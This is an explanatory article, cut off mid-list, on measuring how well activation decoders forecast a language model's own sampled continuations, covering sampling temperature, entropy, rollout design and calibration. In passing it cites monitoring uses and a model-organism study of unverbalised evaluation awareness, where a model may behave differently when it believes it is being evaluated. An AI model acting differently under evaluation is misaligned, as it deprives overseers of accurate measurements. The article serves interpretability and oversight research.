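# Measuring how well activation decoders forecast a language model's own sampled continuations

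## What an activation decoder predicts, and why the future is random

An activation decoder takes activations, the numbers inside a running language model, and turns them into a label, a probability or a sentence that a person can use. Researchers build most of these tools to find out what a model represents at a given moment, but some also forecast what the model will write next. Measuring how often a model misbehaves usually means sampling many answers and checking each one. The rarer the behaviour, the more answers this takes, and as He and Jiralerspong (2026) point out in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, it gives no warning before the behaviour occurs. A forecast from the activations would be available before the model writes the first word of its answer.

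A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a story about a fox on one run and a story about an owl on the next. A decoder that names one animal will therefore sometimes be wrong, no matter how much information it has extracted from the model.

### How a language model writes

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token. The new token joins the text and the cycle starts again. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance enters the draw. If token i has score sᵢ, its probability is

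pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Suppose a story begins "Once there was a little" and the next token will almost certainly be "fox" or "owl", with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature T = 1. Halving the temperature raises the probability of "fox" to 69%, and doubling it lowers that probability to 55%. As T approaches zero, the probability of "fox" approaches 100%, and engineers call this limiting case greedy decoding. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With p = 0.5, it would discard "owl". The probabilities therefore depend on both the model and its sampling settings. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, a study of forecasts of story events, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled at a temperature of 0.9 with p = 0.95, which leaves plenty of room for chance.

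A single sampled token can greatly affect the rest of the text, because every later token depends on it. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced a way to look for such tokens, which is to go back to each token in a finished text, sample many alternative continuations from there, and check whether the final outcome shifts. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a small model, Llama-3.2 3B, as it worked through a question about the profit on a book. The correct answer, a 3% profit, was a real possibility until the model sampled "loss" as the 114th token. After that, nearly all continuations ended in a 3% loss.

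The model's computation before each draw involves no chance. The model passes the text through a series of layers and maintains a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, at every token position. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector after any layer is a running sum of the updates so far. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) briefly explains this "residual stream". Through a mechanism called attention, each position also uses information from all earlier positions, so the vector at the last token of a prompt can carry information from the whole prompt. An activation is this vector at one layer and one position. It is only part of what the model carries forward, since later tokens also attend to the stored results at earlier positions.

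Running the same model on the same text twice produces the same activation, apart from rounding noise. The randomness comes afterwards, when the model's next tokens are sampled. An activation at the end of the prompt may determine the probability that the continuation mentions a fox, but it cannot contain the result of sampling that has not happened yet.

### One run or all the runs

Let the context c be all the text, including any hidden instructions, that the model has processed when the researcher takes the activation h. Let Y be a continuation sampled from the model, also called a rollout. The outcome is Z = g(Y), where g maps each continuation to the property of interest, such as the animal in the story. Sampling repeatedly from c gives the outcome distribution p(Z|c). The decoder's forecast, q(Z|h), assigns a probability to each outcome.

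From the same context, a model might write a fox story 60% of the time and an owl story 40% of the time. A decoder that outputs "fox" is wrong on 40% of runs, and no decoder that must name one animal can do better. But the activation may determine the 60/40 split exactly. If it does, a decoder that outputs "fox 60%, owl 40%" has recovered everything about the outcome that is determined before sampling.

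Counting correct guesses cannot distinguish these two decoders, because both give the fox the higher probability and so both score 60%. A decoder that gave the fox 51% or 99% would also score 60%. The score also rises when the context is easier to predict, even if the decoder is no better. In a context where the model writes about a fox 95% of the time, a decoder that always outputs "fox" scores 95%.

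### Kinds of activation decoder

The simplest decoder is the linear probe. It takes one activation and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list, q(Z|h) = softmax(Wh + b), where softmax converts scores to probabilities as defined above, with T = 1. Training adjusts the matrix W and the vector b until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether a layer's activations revealed properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length. Those properties describe text the model has already processed, but the same probe becomes a forecaster when it is trained on labels taken from the continuation.

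What an activation decoder forecasts depends on how the researchers obtained its labels. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on prompt activations to predict, among other things, which of four animal characters would appear in a story. These probes did clearly better than chance. But the team used greedy decoding, so each prompt had only one continuation. If the model gave 60/40 odds between a fox and another animal at the decisive token, the prompt would be labeled "fox". Accuracy on such labels therefore doesn't show whether the activation encodes those odds.

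Jung and colleagues sampled their 2,000 stories and trained linear probes to predict whether a coming event would change a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Each point in a story had only one continuation, so each label came from a single draw. A probe can still learn probabilities from such labels. If many contexts produce similar activations and 60% of them lead to a fox, the probe will settle near 0.6. But single draws make that prediction harder to check, because the same 0.6 could come from contexts that each have a 60% chance of leading to a fox, or from a mixture in which 60% of contexts always lead to one and the rest never do.

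Zur and colleagues removed that ambiguity by resampling. At each token in a piece of reasoning, they estimated the distribution of final answers over many continuations, and they trained a linear probe to predict that distribution. He and Jiralerspong also used several rollouts per prompt, but they predicted a summary vector, the average activation over the answer. They distinguish a point forecast, which gives the expected vector, from a distribution forecast, which gives the spread of vectors across rollouts. The distinction matters here too, because the average of a fox story and an owl story may resemble neither. Their two distribution models ranked unseen prompts by how much the answers would vary, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.69, but overstated the variation by factors of about 1.5 and 1.3.

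Patching methods need no labels. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs a model on one prompt, copies an activation, and uses it to replace the activation at X in a second, unrelated prompt such as "Tell me facts about X". The text the model then generates is the decoder's output. The basic version involves no training, so it has no training target. The framework also covers the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the most likely next tokens. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used patching to predict several tokens ahead. In all of these methods, the layers after the patch can add information of their own, so a correct answer does not prove that the activation stored all of it.

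A more ambitious approach trains a second language model to take activations as input. In *LatentQA*, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), this decoder receives an activation and a question, both of which it uses to answer in ordinary language. It is trained on activations with matching questions and answers. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a setup in which the activation replaces a placeholder token and only the answer counts towards the training loss. A typical question concerns hidden instructions in the prompt, so the decoder learns to describe the model's present state.

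In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. The decoders take one or more activations and a question, and learn from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions, yes/no classification, and prediction of the 1 to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The third task therefore includes predicting future text. But Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) note in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that the decoders' answers come without any measure of confidence.

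*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains a decoder mainly to predict upcoming text. An encoder reduces each activation to 16 active "concepts" out of 32,768. The decoder, itself a language model, predicts the next 16 tokens of a web page from those concepts and whichever of the 16 tokens it has already seen. Further training teaches the decoder to answer questions about the beliefs of the model that produced the activations, such as its assumptions about the user.

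Natural language autoencoders have a different objective, which is to reconstruct the present activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One turns an activation into a short English explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. An explanation may still mention the future. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 had finished the first line of a couplet, the explanation already gave "rabbit" as the closing rhyme. But explanations also contain false details, and the training does not reward correct probabilities. Denamganaï (2026) observes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the training score does not require an explanation to rule out a rival account. Better reconstruction also does not guarantee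 a more useful explanation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that performance on some of their tests fell late in training while reconstruction was still improving.

Even the decoders trained on future text mostly learn to predict what the author of a web page wrote next, which may be quite unlike what the model would write from there. Huang and colleagues also tried training their decoder to match the model's own next-token probabilities, with slightly worse results, but they took those probabilities along the web text rather than using the model's own rollouts. The more recent *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) comes closer to using the model's own continuations. It gives a model a separate "observer" role, which answers questions about the model's behaviour, and compares this method with an activation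 oracle trained partly on behaviour prediction. For questions about future behaviour, the observer's training data draw on five sampled responses per prompt, to avoid the noise of a single one.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Comparing a forecast with a distribution requires a unit of uncertainty. Information theory starts from the surprise of an outcome, −log₂ of its probability, which is 1 bit for an event with probability one half and 3.32 bits for an event with probability one tenth. Entropy is the average surprise:

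H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits, which is the probability-weighted average of the surprisal of heads (0.152 bits) and tails (3.32 bits).

Entropy supposes that the forecaster uses the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is the average surprise of a forecaster who uses q while outcomes follow p:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(z) log₂ q(z)

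Someone who takes the 90/10 coin for a fair one pays 1 bit per toss. Someone who takes a fair coin for a 90/10 one pays 1.737 bits. The excess over the entropy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the price of having the wrong probabilities:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(z) log₂ [p(z)/q(z)] = H(p, q) − H(p)

The KL divergence is 0.531 bits for the first mistake and 0.737 bits for the second, so swapping p and q changes the result. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Zur and colleagues used KL divergence both to train their probe and to test it. The loss was 0.11 with activations from a middle layer, compared with 1.53 for a forecast that gave every answer equal probability. The evidence is thin because the probe was trained and tested on different token positions from the same ten questions.

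Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once something else is known. Put the fair coin and the 90/10 coin in a bag, draw one at random and toss it. For someone who can see which coin it is, the remaining uncertainty is the average of 1 and 0.469:

H(Z|C) = Σ p(c) H(Z|c) = 0.734 bits

For someone who cannot see the coin, heads has a probability of 70% and the entropy is 0.881 bits. The difference is the mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty that comes from knowing the coin:

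I(Z;C) = H(Z) − H(Z|C) = 0.147 bits

When an activation h takes the place of the coin's identity, I(Z;h) measures how much information h gives about the outcome across a collection of contexts. Because the model computes h from the context c, h can't give more information about the outcome than c does. With only one context, the mutual information is zero, even if h fixes the odds exactly. For example, if a researcher samples a thousand stories from one prompt and takes the activation at the end of the prompt, h is the same every time.

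For the fox and the owl, the entropy is 0.971 bits. A decoder that outputs 60/40 has this average loss per story, which is the lowest possible. One that puts 99% on the fox averages 2.67 bits, and one that puts 100% on the fox has an infinite loss the first time a story has an owl. A decoder that outputs 50/50 averages 1 bit, only 0.029 more than the perfect forecast. A forecast that gives eight animals equal probability averages 3 bits, just over 2 more than the perfect forecast.

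## Choosing the outcome and sampling the model's continuations

The 0.971 bits of uncertainty about the fox and the owl apply to one prompt, one way of labelling stories and one set of sampling settings. Changing any of these changes the true probabilities, and so the forecast a decoder should make. Researchers therefore must choose all three before training a decoder, and readers need to know them to interpret its score.

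### What to predict, and from where

The outcome function g turns a continuation into a label. Dong and colleagues used six labels: the number of tokens in a response, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question, whether that answer was correct, and whether the model's stance on a statement matched the facts. They required that the first token of the response not reveal the outcome. This is sensible because the model's own next-token probabilities already forecast the first token.

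The function also needs a rule for stories that contain no animal or more than one. Dong and colleagues discarded both kinds, kept the four most common animals for each model, and balanced the data so that each appeared equally often. Balancing makes chance performance easy to state (25%), but it also changes the odds. Suppose that foxes outnumber owls three to one across all prompts. Balancing then removes two-thirds of the fox stories, so prompts with true odds of 60/40 for the fox enter the training data at 33/67. A decoder that fitted these data perfectly would favour the owl on those prompts. To forecast what the model will actually write, it is better to keep the natural frequencies and add separate labels for "no animal" and "several animals".

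The horizon is how far ahead the outcome lies. It can be a fixed number of tokens or the point where an event occurs, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses both. Its probes predict the token k places ahead in general text and a rhyme word from the line break before it. A fixed distance would work badly for rhymes because the rhyme word might come six tokens after the break in one couplet and nine in another.

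Length caps also limit how far ahead outcomes can be measured. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict response length, stopped every response at 1,024 tokens, and dropped those that had not finished. For Llama-3.1-8B, this removed less than 0.5% of responses to grade-school maths problems, but 31% to 37.5% of responses in a dataset that calls for long reasoning. They state that their results apply only to responses that finished within the cap. If a prompt leads to a short answer half the time and a very long one otherwise, dropping the long ones makes the short answer look certain. Keeping the long responses and labelling them "unfinished at 1,024 tokens" would avoid this.

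The position of the activation determines the context c. At the end of the prompt, c is the prompt alone. Fifty tokens later, c also includes the fifty sampled tokens, and the outcome distribution may have changed a lot. When Dong and colleagues applied their probes at successive points in a response, accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose towards the end. Greedy decoding had fixed the outcome from the beginning, so the dip must reflect a change in how well the probes could extract it. With sampled text, the outcome distribution also changes during the response, so a fall in accuracy is harder to interpret.

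The mix of texts can also change with position. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) attributes most of an apparent loss of accuracy at later reasoning steps to a selection effect, in which only long responses reach those steps and long responses tend to come from harder questions. A fair comparison between positions uses the same texts at each position.

Many studies try several positions and layers and keep the best. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained a separate probe for every combination of layer and position in the tokens after the instruction. With so many probes, some will score well by luck, so choosing the best one requires data separate from the final test. Whether the type of probe matters can also depend on the outcome. In the same paper, small neural networks did little or no better than linear probes at predicting success on a single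 standard answer, but clearly better at predicting whether the majority vote of five answers would be right for GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.64. (AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.) The majority vote also has different odds of success from a single answer. A model that is right 60% of the time gets at least three of five answers right 68% of the time.

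### The sampler is part of the target

Suppose the next token of a story determines which animal appears. Three possible tokens, each with a probability of 20%, lead to a fox, and a fourth, with a probability of 40%, leads to an owl. At temperature T = 1, the fox has a 60% chance. Temperature acts on individual tokens, so lowering it favors the owl, which has the most likely token. The chance of a fox falls to 43% at T = 0.5, 23% at T = 0.3, and 0% under greedy decoding.

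A decoder that had learned the odds at T = 0.3 perfectly would forecast a 23% chance of a fox. On stories sampled at T = 1, its average loss would be 1.42 bits, compared with 1 bit for a 50/50 guess. It would do worse than the guess only because it had learned the odds for a different temperature.

There is also no formula that converts the outcome probabilities from one temperature to another. Applying the temperature directly to the 60/40 odds would give the fox 69% at T = 0.5, which moves it in the wrong direction. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves a related result, that lowering the temperature token by token does not give the same distribution as sharpening the probabilities of complete texts. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), the model is unsure how to continue after one particular first token. Answers that begin with that token have a total probability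 of 0.308 at T = 0.5, but applying the equivalent sharpening to complete answers gives them 0.213.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how often four models solved problems in coding, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. For each question, they typically sampled 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. At temperature zero, a model either always or never solves a given question. Some questions that it never solves at zero are easy for it at a temperature only slightly higher. These differences between questions are partly hidden in the average results. GPT-OSS 20B solved 34% of coding attempts at a temperature of 0.1, 41% at 0.9 and under 1% at 2.0. Orly and colleagues did not test any decoders, but their results imply that a decoder trained on temperature-zero answers would learn to forecast failure on questions that the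 model usually gets right at a slightly higher temperature.

Truncation matters for a similar reason. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that top-p sampling and top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, exist because an occasional very unlikely token can spoil a text. Both methods can reduce an outcome's probability to exactly zero. A decoder trained on truncated samples may then give almost no probability to an outcome that does occur without truncation, resulting in a very large log loss.

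An experiment's record should include all of these settings. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) acknowledges that the script that generated its rollouts is lost, and that nobody can recover the temperature, top-p value, random seed or stop strings from the stored rollouts. The rollouts still show what the model did under some sampler, but nobody can be sure of drawing more from the same distribution.

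### Grouping texts by meaning

Two long continuations are almost never identical, so if each distinct text counted as its own outcome, almost every outcome would occur only once. Researchers therefore have to group texts that mean the same thing. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" both mean that a patient needs prompt attention. The model gives these phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one wording of the prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under another that conveys the same information. The most likely phrase changes, but the probability of an urgent response is 0.60 both times.

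Dixon's other responses are "routine follow-up" at 0.25, "insufficient information" at 0.10 and everything else at 0.05. Over the five phrases, the entropy is 1.98 bits with the first wording and, if those three stay the same, 2.04 bits with the second. Merging the two urgent phrases brings it down to 1.49 bits in both cases. The general rule is

H(phrase) = H(group) + H(phrase | group)

where the last term is the uncertainty about wording that remains once the meaning is known. Merging categories can therefore only lower the entropy or leave it unchanged. Taken far enough, it makes any decoder look excellent. If the only category is "a story about an animal", the entropy is close to zero and there is almost nothing left to forecast. It is best to fix the groups before seeing any decoder's results, and to choose them for the use that the forecast will serve. Someone who wants warning of dangerous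 advice needs to separate dangerous from harmless answers, and has no need to separate polite from blunt ones.

For open-ended text, a second language model often groups the continuations, and its mistakes look like randomness in the first model. If the first model always writes about a fox and the second mislabels 5% of the stories as owl stories, the measured entropy is 0.29 bits when the true value is zero. No decoder could predict those errors from the activation at the end of the prompt. Checking a sample of labels by hand gives a rough estimate of the error rate.

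### What greedy labels show and hide

Dong and colleagues took their labels from greedy responses. They reported F1 scores for categorical outcomes, such as the animal. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. With balanced classes, F1 is close to accuracy. The researchers reported correlations for response length and the number of reasoning steps. The scores stayed above chance even when they trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another for the same task.

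Before the model writes a word, its activations carry information about the response that greedy decoding will produce, but this finding doesn't show how probable that response is. Dixon compares the distributions (0.51, 0.48, 0.01) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Both have the same most likely outcome. If greedy decoding produces it, the two prompts receive the same label, even though the entropy is 1.07 bits for the first distribution and 0.16 bits for the second.

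When two outcomes are almost equally likely, F1 can reward a poor forecast and penalize a good one. Suppose a prompt leads to a fox 51% of the time and an owl 49% of the time, and the greedy story has a fox. A probe that gives the fox 99% matches the greedy label, but its average loss on sampled stories would be 3.26 bits, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 50% for each animal. Another probe might estimate every probability to within two percentage points but give the fox 49%, and F1 would count it as wrong. Correlation can also miss large errors, since a probe that always predicts twice the true length correlates perfectly with the true length.

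The greedy response may not belong to the most likely outcome, as in the example of the fox with three openings. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that greedy labels may miss features of sampled text. They suggest averaging the outcome over perhaps ten samples, or training probes on the whole distribution, and leave both to future work. Zur and colleagues have since tried the second approach.

### Forking Paths Analysis, step by step

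The method that *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* introduced estimates an outcome distribution at every token of a text. It has four steps:

1. Generate one response, called the base path, usually by greedy decoding, and record the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each position.
2. At each position, list the tokens that had a probability of at least 5%, including the one in the base path.
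3. Append each of these tokens to the base path up to that point, and sample 30 continuations from there.
4. Extract the final answer from each continuation, and combine the answers in proportion to the probabilities of the tokens that led to them.

For example, suppose the next word in a story is "red" with probability 60% or "wise" with probability 40%. After "red", 27 of 30 continuations have a fox, and after "wise", 6 of 30 do. The probability of a fox at this position is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. Pooling the 60 continuations would give 55%, because it treats the two words as equally likely.

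The published formula also multiplies each continuation by its own probability. Taken literally, this counts probability twice, because likely continuations already appear more often in a random sample. For a forecasting target, every sampled continuation after a given token should count equally. The token weights in the fourth step also need to come from the sampler that the decoder is meant to forecast. If that sampler uses a temperature of 0.3, the probabilities at T = 1 would be the wrong weights.

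One of the questions in the original work, which used GPT-3.5, asks about an actress born on June 19, 1972. Across 300 complete responses sampled from the start, the most common answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. The greedy response named Mia Sara. Along the greedy response, Tunney remained the most likely final answer until the 34th token, where the name "Mia" began. Nearly all continuations sampled from that point on ended with the wrong actress. A probe trained on greedy labels would have learned to predict "Mia Sara" for this prompt, although the model usually gives another answer.

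The analysis is expensive, at roughly a million tokens for a single base path.

### How much noise the samples leave

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, studied how quickly these estimates stabilize. They used 100 multiple-choice questions and two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They sampled 200 continuations at temperature 1 for each likely alternative token, at every token position in Llama's responses and at every sentence in DeepSeek's, which are longer. The outcome was A, B, C, D or "other", and they capped continuations at 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek. The dataset contained 1.77 billion tokens.

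Error here is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, the distance between 60/40 and 50/50 is 0.1. If the samples are independent, the error should fall as one over the square root of their number, which is a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. The slope was −0.49 on two questions with 1,000 samples each. For the full dataset, the slopes in the main text and the appendix differ slightly, but all lie between −0.46 and −0.48. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many samples.

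With 200 samples, estimates from separate runs still differed by 0.0451 on average, almost the same as the 0.0442 within a run. This suggests the model was consistent across runs and the differences came from random sampling. That sampling noise also limits how precisely decoders can be tested. Both estimates contribute to the gap of 0.045, so a perfect forecast compared with just one of them would still appear to be off by about 0.03. Two decoders with errors of 0.035 and 0.04 against such a reference may both be close to perfect.

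Sharing samples between neighbouring tokens reduces noise, because the outcome distribution usually changes little from one token to the next. Bigelow and colleagues split the text into segments where they detect sharp changes, then average the counts within each segment, giving more weight to nearby tokens. When they resampled at every fourth token, this was equivalent to drawing 5 times as many samples for estimates based on 5 samples and 3.3 times as many for estimates based on 30, but it gave no benefit for estimates based on 100. Resampling at every token raised these multiples to 22.1, 7.3 and 1.6.

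Smoothing does worst at the sharpest forks, which matter most for forecasting. It helps around moderate forks, where the distribution shifts by at least 0.10 between neighbouring positions. Its advantage disappears at a threshold of 0.15, and at 0.20, which 21 questions reached, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Wider spacing between sampled positions also increases the error near a fork. With 30 samples, the error rose from 0.067 at a spacing of four tokens to 0.159 at sixteen, where the analysis in effect missed the fork. The method's 90% credible intervals contained the true value only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop it, and Bigelow and colleagues recommend using the estimates without the intervals.

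### How many rollouts, and from how many contexts

For a single context and a yes/no outcome with probability p, the standard error of an estimate from R rollouts is √(p(1−p)/R).

| Rollouts | Standard error if p = 50% | Standard error if p = 10% | Chance of never seeing an outcome with p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 9.5 points | 90% |
| 30 | 9.1 points | 5.5 points | 74% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 37% |
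| 200 | 3.5 points | 2.1 points | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

Ten rollouts are enough to tell a near-certain outcome from an uncertain one. Telling 60/40 from 50/50 takes at least 100, and estimating a probability near one half to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385. Finding forks takes fewer samples than estimating probabilities. In the original Forking Paths work, 10 to 20 samples per token gave nearly the same number of sharp changes as 30.

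These numbers apply to someone who wants to know the odds in one particular context. Most decoder studies want an average score over many contexts, which calls for a different design. With M contexts and R rollouts from each, the variance of the average loss is approximately

σ_b²/M + σ_w²/(MR)

where σ_b is the spread of the decoder's expected loss between contexts and σ_w is the spread of its loss between rollouts from the same context. More rollouts per context reduce only the second term. Suppose that σ_b is 0.5 bits, σ_w is 1 bit and the budget is 10,000 rollouts. Fifty contexts with 200 rollouts each give a standard error of 0.071 bits, while 5,000 contexts with two each give 0.012. Positions within the same text are poor substitutes for new contexts, because their outcome distributions are so similar. Very long prompts shift the balance somewhat towards more rollouts per context, since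 each new prompt costs computation.

We need two rollouts per context, rather than one, to distinguish contexts that each split 60/40 between fox and owl stories from a 60/40 mixture of all-fox and all-owl contexts. Two stories from the same context have the same animal 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) in the first case and always in the second.

Training can also work with few rollouts per context. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) fits a linear probe directly to the counts of successful rollouts. If k of n rollouts from a context succeed and the probe's forecast is q, the loss is −k log q − (n−k) log(1−q), apart from a constant. A context with two rollouts therefore carries less weight than one with twenty, and one success in two is not treated as a true probability of 50%. All the rollouts from one context should go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a decoder can score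 well by recognising contexts it saw in training.

A practical design combines a large set of contexts, with two to ten rollouts each, and a smaller set, with several hundred rollouts each, for checking individual forecasts. Merzouk and colleagues used a similar design on a modest scale, training their length probe on one response per prompt and then drawing ten new responses to each test prompt in a set of grade-school maths problems. Predicting the length of one response from the median of the other nine gave an average error of 34.8 tokens. The probe's average error was 42.3 tokens, so most of it came from the randomness of the responses. Ten draws per prompt are enough to estimate an average error, but they would give a poor estimate of entropy for any single prompt, because small samples make a model look more predictable than it is.

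## Getting probabilities out of a decoder

Rollouts estimate the outcome distribution p(Z|c). To be compared with this estimate, a decoder's forecast q(Z|h) must assign a probability to each outcome, and these probabilities must sum to 1. A softmax probe outputs them directly, but a decoder that answers in words outputs text such as "a fox". Different ways of turning this answer into a probability can give very different results for the same activation.

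### Probes trained on rollout counts

Suppose that n_z of a context's rollouts have outcome z. The usual loss for a softmax probe is then

loss = −Σ_z n_z log q(z|h)

With two outcomes, this is the binomial loss from *Where to Spend Rollouts*. Zur and colleagues minimised the KL divergence from the estimated distribution to the forecast. For any one context, the same forecast minimises both losses, because they differ only by a scale factor and a term that doesn't depend on the probe. But the KL loss gives a context with two rollouts as much weight as one with two hundred. Running a trained probe takes almost no compute, so nearly all the compute goes to the rollouts.

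The binomial loss assumes that the rollouts from a context are independent draws with the same outcome probabilities. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* breaks this assumption by using one greedy rollout and K−1 rollouts sampled at a temperature of 0.7. If the sampled stories have a fox 60% of the time and the greedy story has an owl, the expected share of foxes is 45% for K = 4, 52.5% for K = 8 and 56% for K = 16. A probe trained on these counts would learn probabilities that depend on K. Leaving out the greedy rollout removes this dependence.

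A variant called the beta-binomial loss also estimates how far the true odds may lie from the forecast. The probe has a second output, s, and the loss for k successes in n rollouts is

loss = −log [B(k + sq, n − k + s(1−q)) / B(sq, s(1−q))]

where B is the beta function. This treats the true probabilities of similar-looking contexts as draws from a beta distribution with mean q and variance q(1−q)/(s+1). *Where to Spend Rollouts* restricts s to values between 0.25 and 16. For a forecast of 60%, s = 16 means that the true probabilities typically lie about 12 percentage points from the forecast, while s = 0.25 means that most contexts almost always succeed or almost always fail. With only one rollout per context, s cancels out of the formula, so the probe cannot learn it.

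A probe can rank cases well and still give poor probabilities. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a rollout from a forecasting model would end in a correct answer. Some probes combined the activations at different positions using learned attention weights, and others used the covariance of those activations. Both kinds separated right from wrong answers about equally well, but the attention probes were persistently overconfident, while the covariance probes were much better calibrated.

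### Turning written answers into probabilities

If the possible outcomes are known in advance, a researcher can score each one as an answer to the question. Let p_D be the decoder's next-token probabilities. The score of candidate z is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and a softmax over the candidates gives the forecast:

S_z = Σ_t log p_D(z_t | question, h, z_<t)

q(z|h) = exp(S_z) / Σ_z′ exp(S_z′)

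This "forced choice" takes one short run of the decoder per candidate. Its main weakness is that the list can leave out possible outcomes. If one story in ten has a bear and the list contains only foxes and owls, the forecast probabilities for those two still add up to 100%. Adding "none of these" as a candidate helps.

The order of the options can also affect the scores. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an activation oracle whether a model believed it was in "evaluation" or "deployment", using both orders, and averaged the difference between the two options' scores. For example, if the difference is 2.0 in one order (88% for "evaluation") and 0.4 in the other (60%), the average is 1.2 (77%).

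Repeated sampling doesn't require a list. The researcher asks the decoder the same question k times and uses the share of answers that name each outcome, q(z|h) = k_z/k. This takes k generations and can forecast a probability of zero for outcomes that are possible. If the decoder's underlying probability for an owl is 5%, twenty answers will include no owl 36% of the time, giving a forecast of 0%. A single owl story among the language model's continuations then makes the log loss infinite.

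The usual remedy is to add a small number a to each of the m counts:

q(z|h) = (k_z + a) / (k + am)

With a = 1 and two outcomes, an outcome that never appears in twenty answers gets a probability of 4.5%. With twenty outcomes, a = 1 is far too large, because an outcome named in all twenty answers would get only 52.5%. Reducing a to 0.05 raises this to 95.5% and leaves 0.24% for each of the others. The best value of a depends on the decoder, so researchers should choose it on separate data.

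Counts of the model's own rollouts have the same problem. In one training run in *Where to Spend Rollouts*, maths problems with no correct answer in eight attempts received 104 further attempts on average, of which 3.6 were correct. The true success rate was therefore about 3.5%, while the raw count gave 0% and the formula with a = 1 gave 10%.

Some decoders predict the continuation itself, without answering a question about it. For these, the probability of an outcome is the total probability of all the texts that lead to it:

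q(z|h) = Σ_{y: g(y)=z} Π_t q(y_t | y_<t, h)

Dixon sets out this calculation for a language model's own probabilities, and adds a category for texts that express none of the listed outcomes. The calculation is practical for short phrases, but nobody can list every story that contains a fox. Adding up only the most likely texts favours outcomes with standard wordings. If owl stories nearly always open the same way and fox stories open in hundreds of ways, the owl will look too probable. Another option is to sample continuations from the decoder and label them, but this brings back the problem of zeros.

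The probabilities also should not be conditioned on text the model has yet to write. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model that reasons in writing before it moves through a grid. Once the reasoning is written, the probability of the chosen move is close to 1, so they estimated the model's uncertainty from repeated runs instead.

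The method that takes the least compute is to ask the decoder how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100, which requires one extra answer. This gives a probability only for the outcome the decoder named and doesn't show how to divide the remaining probability among the other outcomes.

### Five methods tested on secret words

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, compared five such methods on a task with known answers. They used twenty fine-tuned copies of a model, each of which hints at one secret word, such as "moon" or "snow", but never writes it. They sent each copy a message such as "Hint me" and took the activations at the last ten tokens. The oracle received these activations and a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?", but none of the text.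 Twenty words, 100 messages and three questions gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. Random guessing among the twenty words would be right 5% of the time.

The four oracles were built on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Besides forced choice over the twenty words, the methods were:

- the probability of the answer word's tokens in a single greedy answer
- the share of the most common word among twenty sampled answers
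- a stated number from 0 to 100
- the probability of "very high" when the oracle must rate its confidence with one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high"

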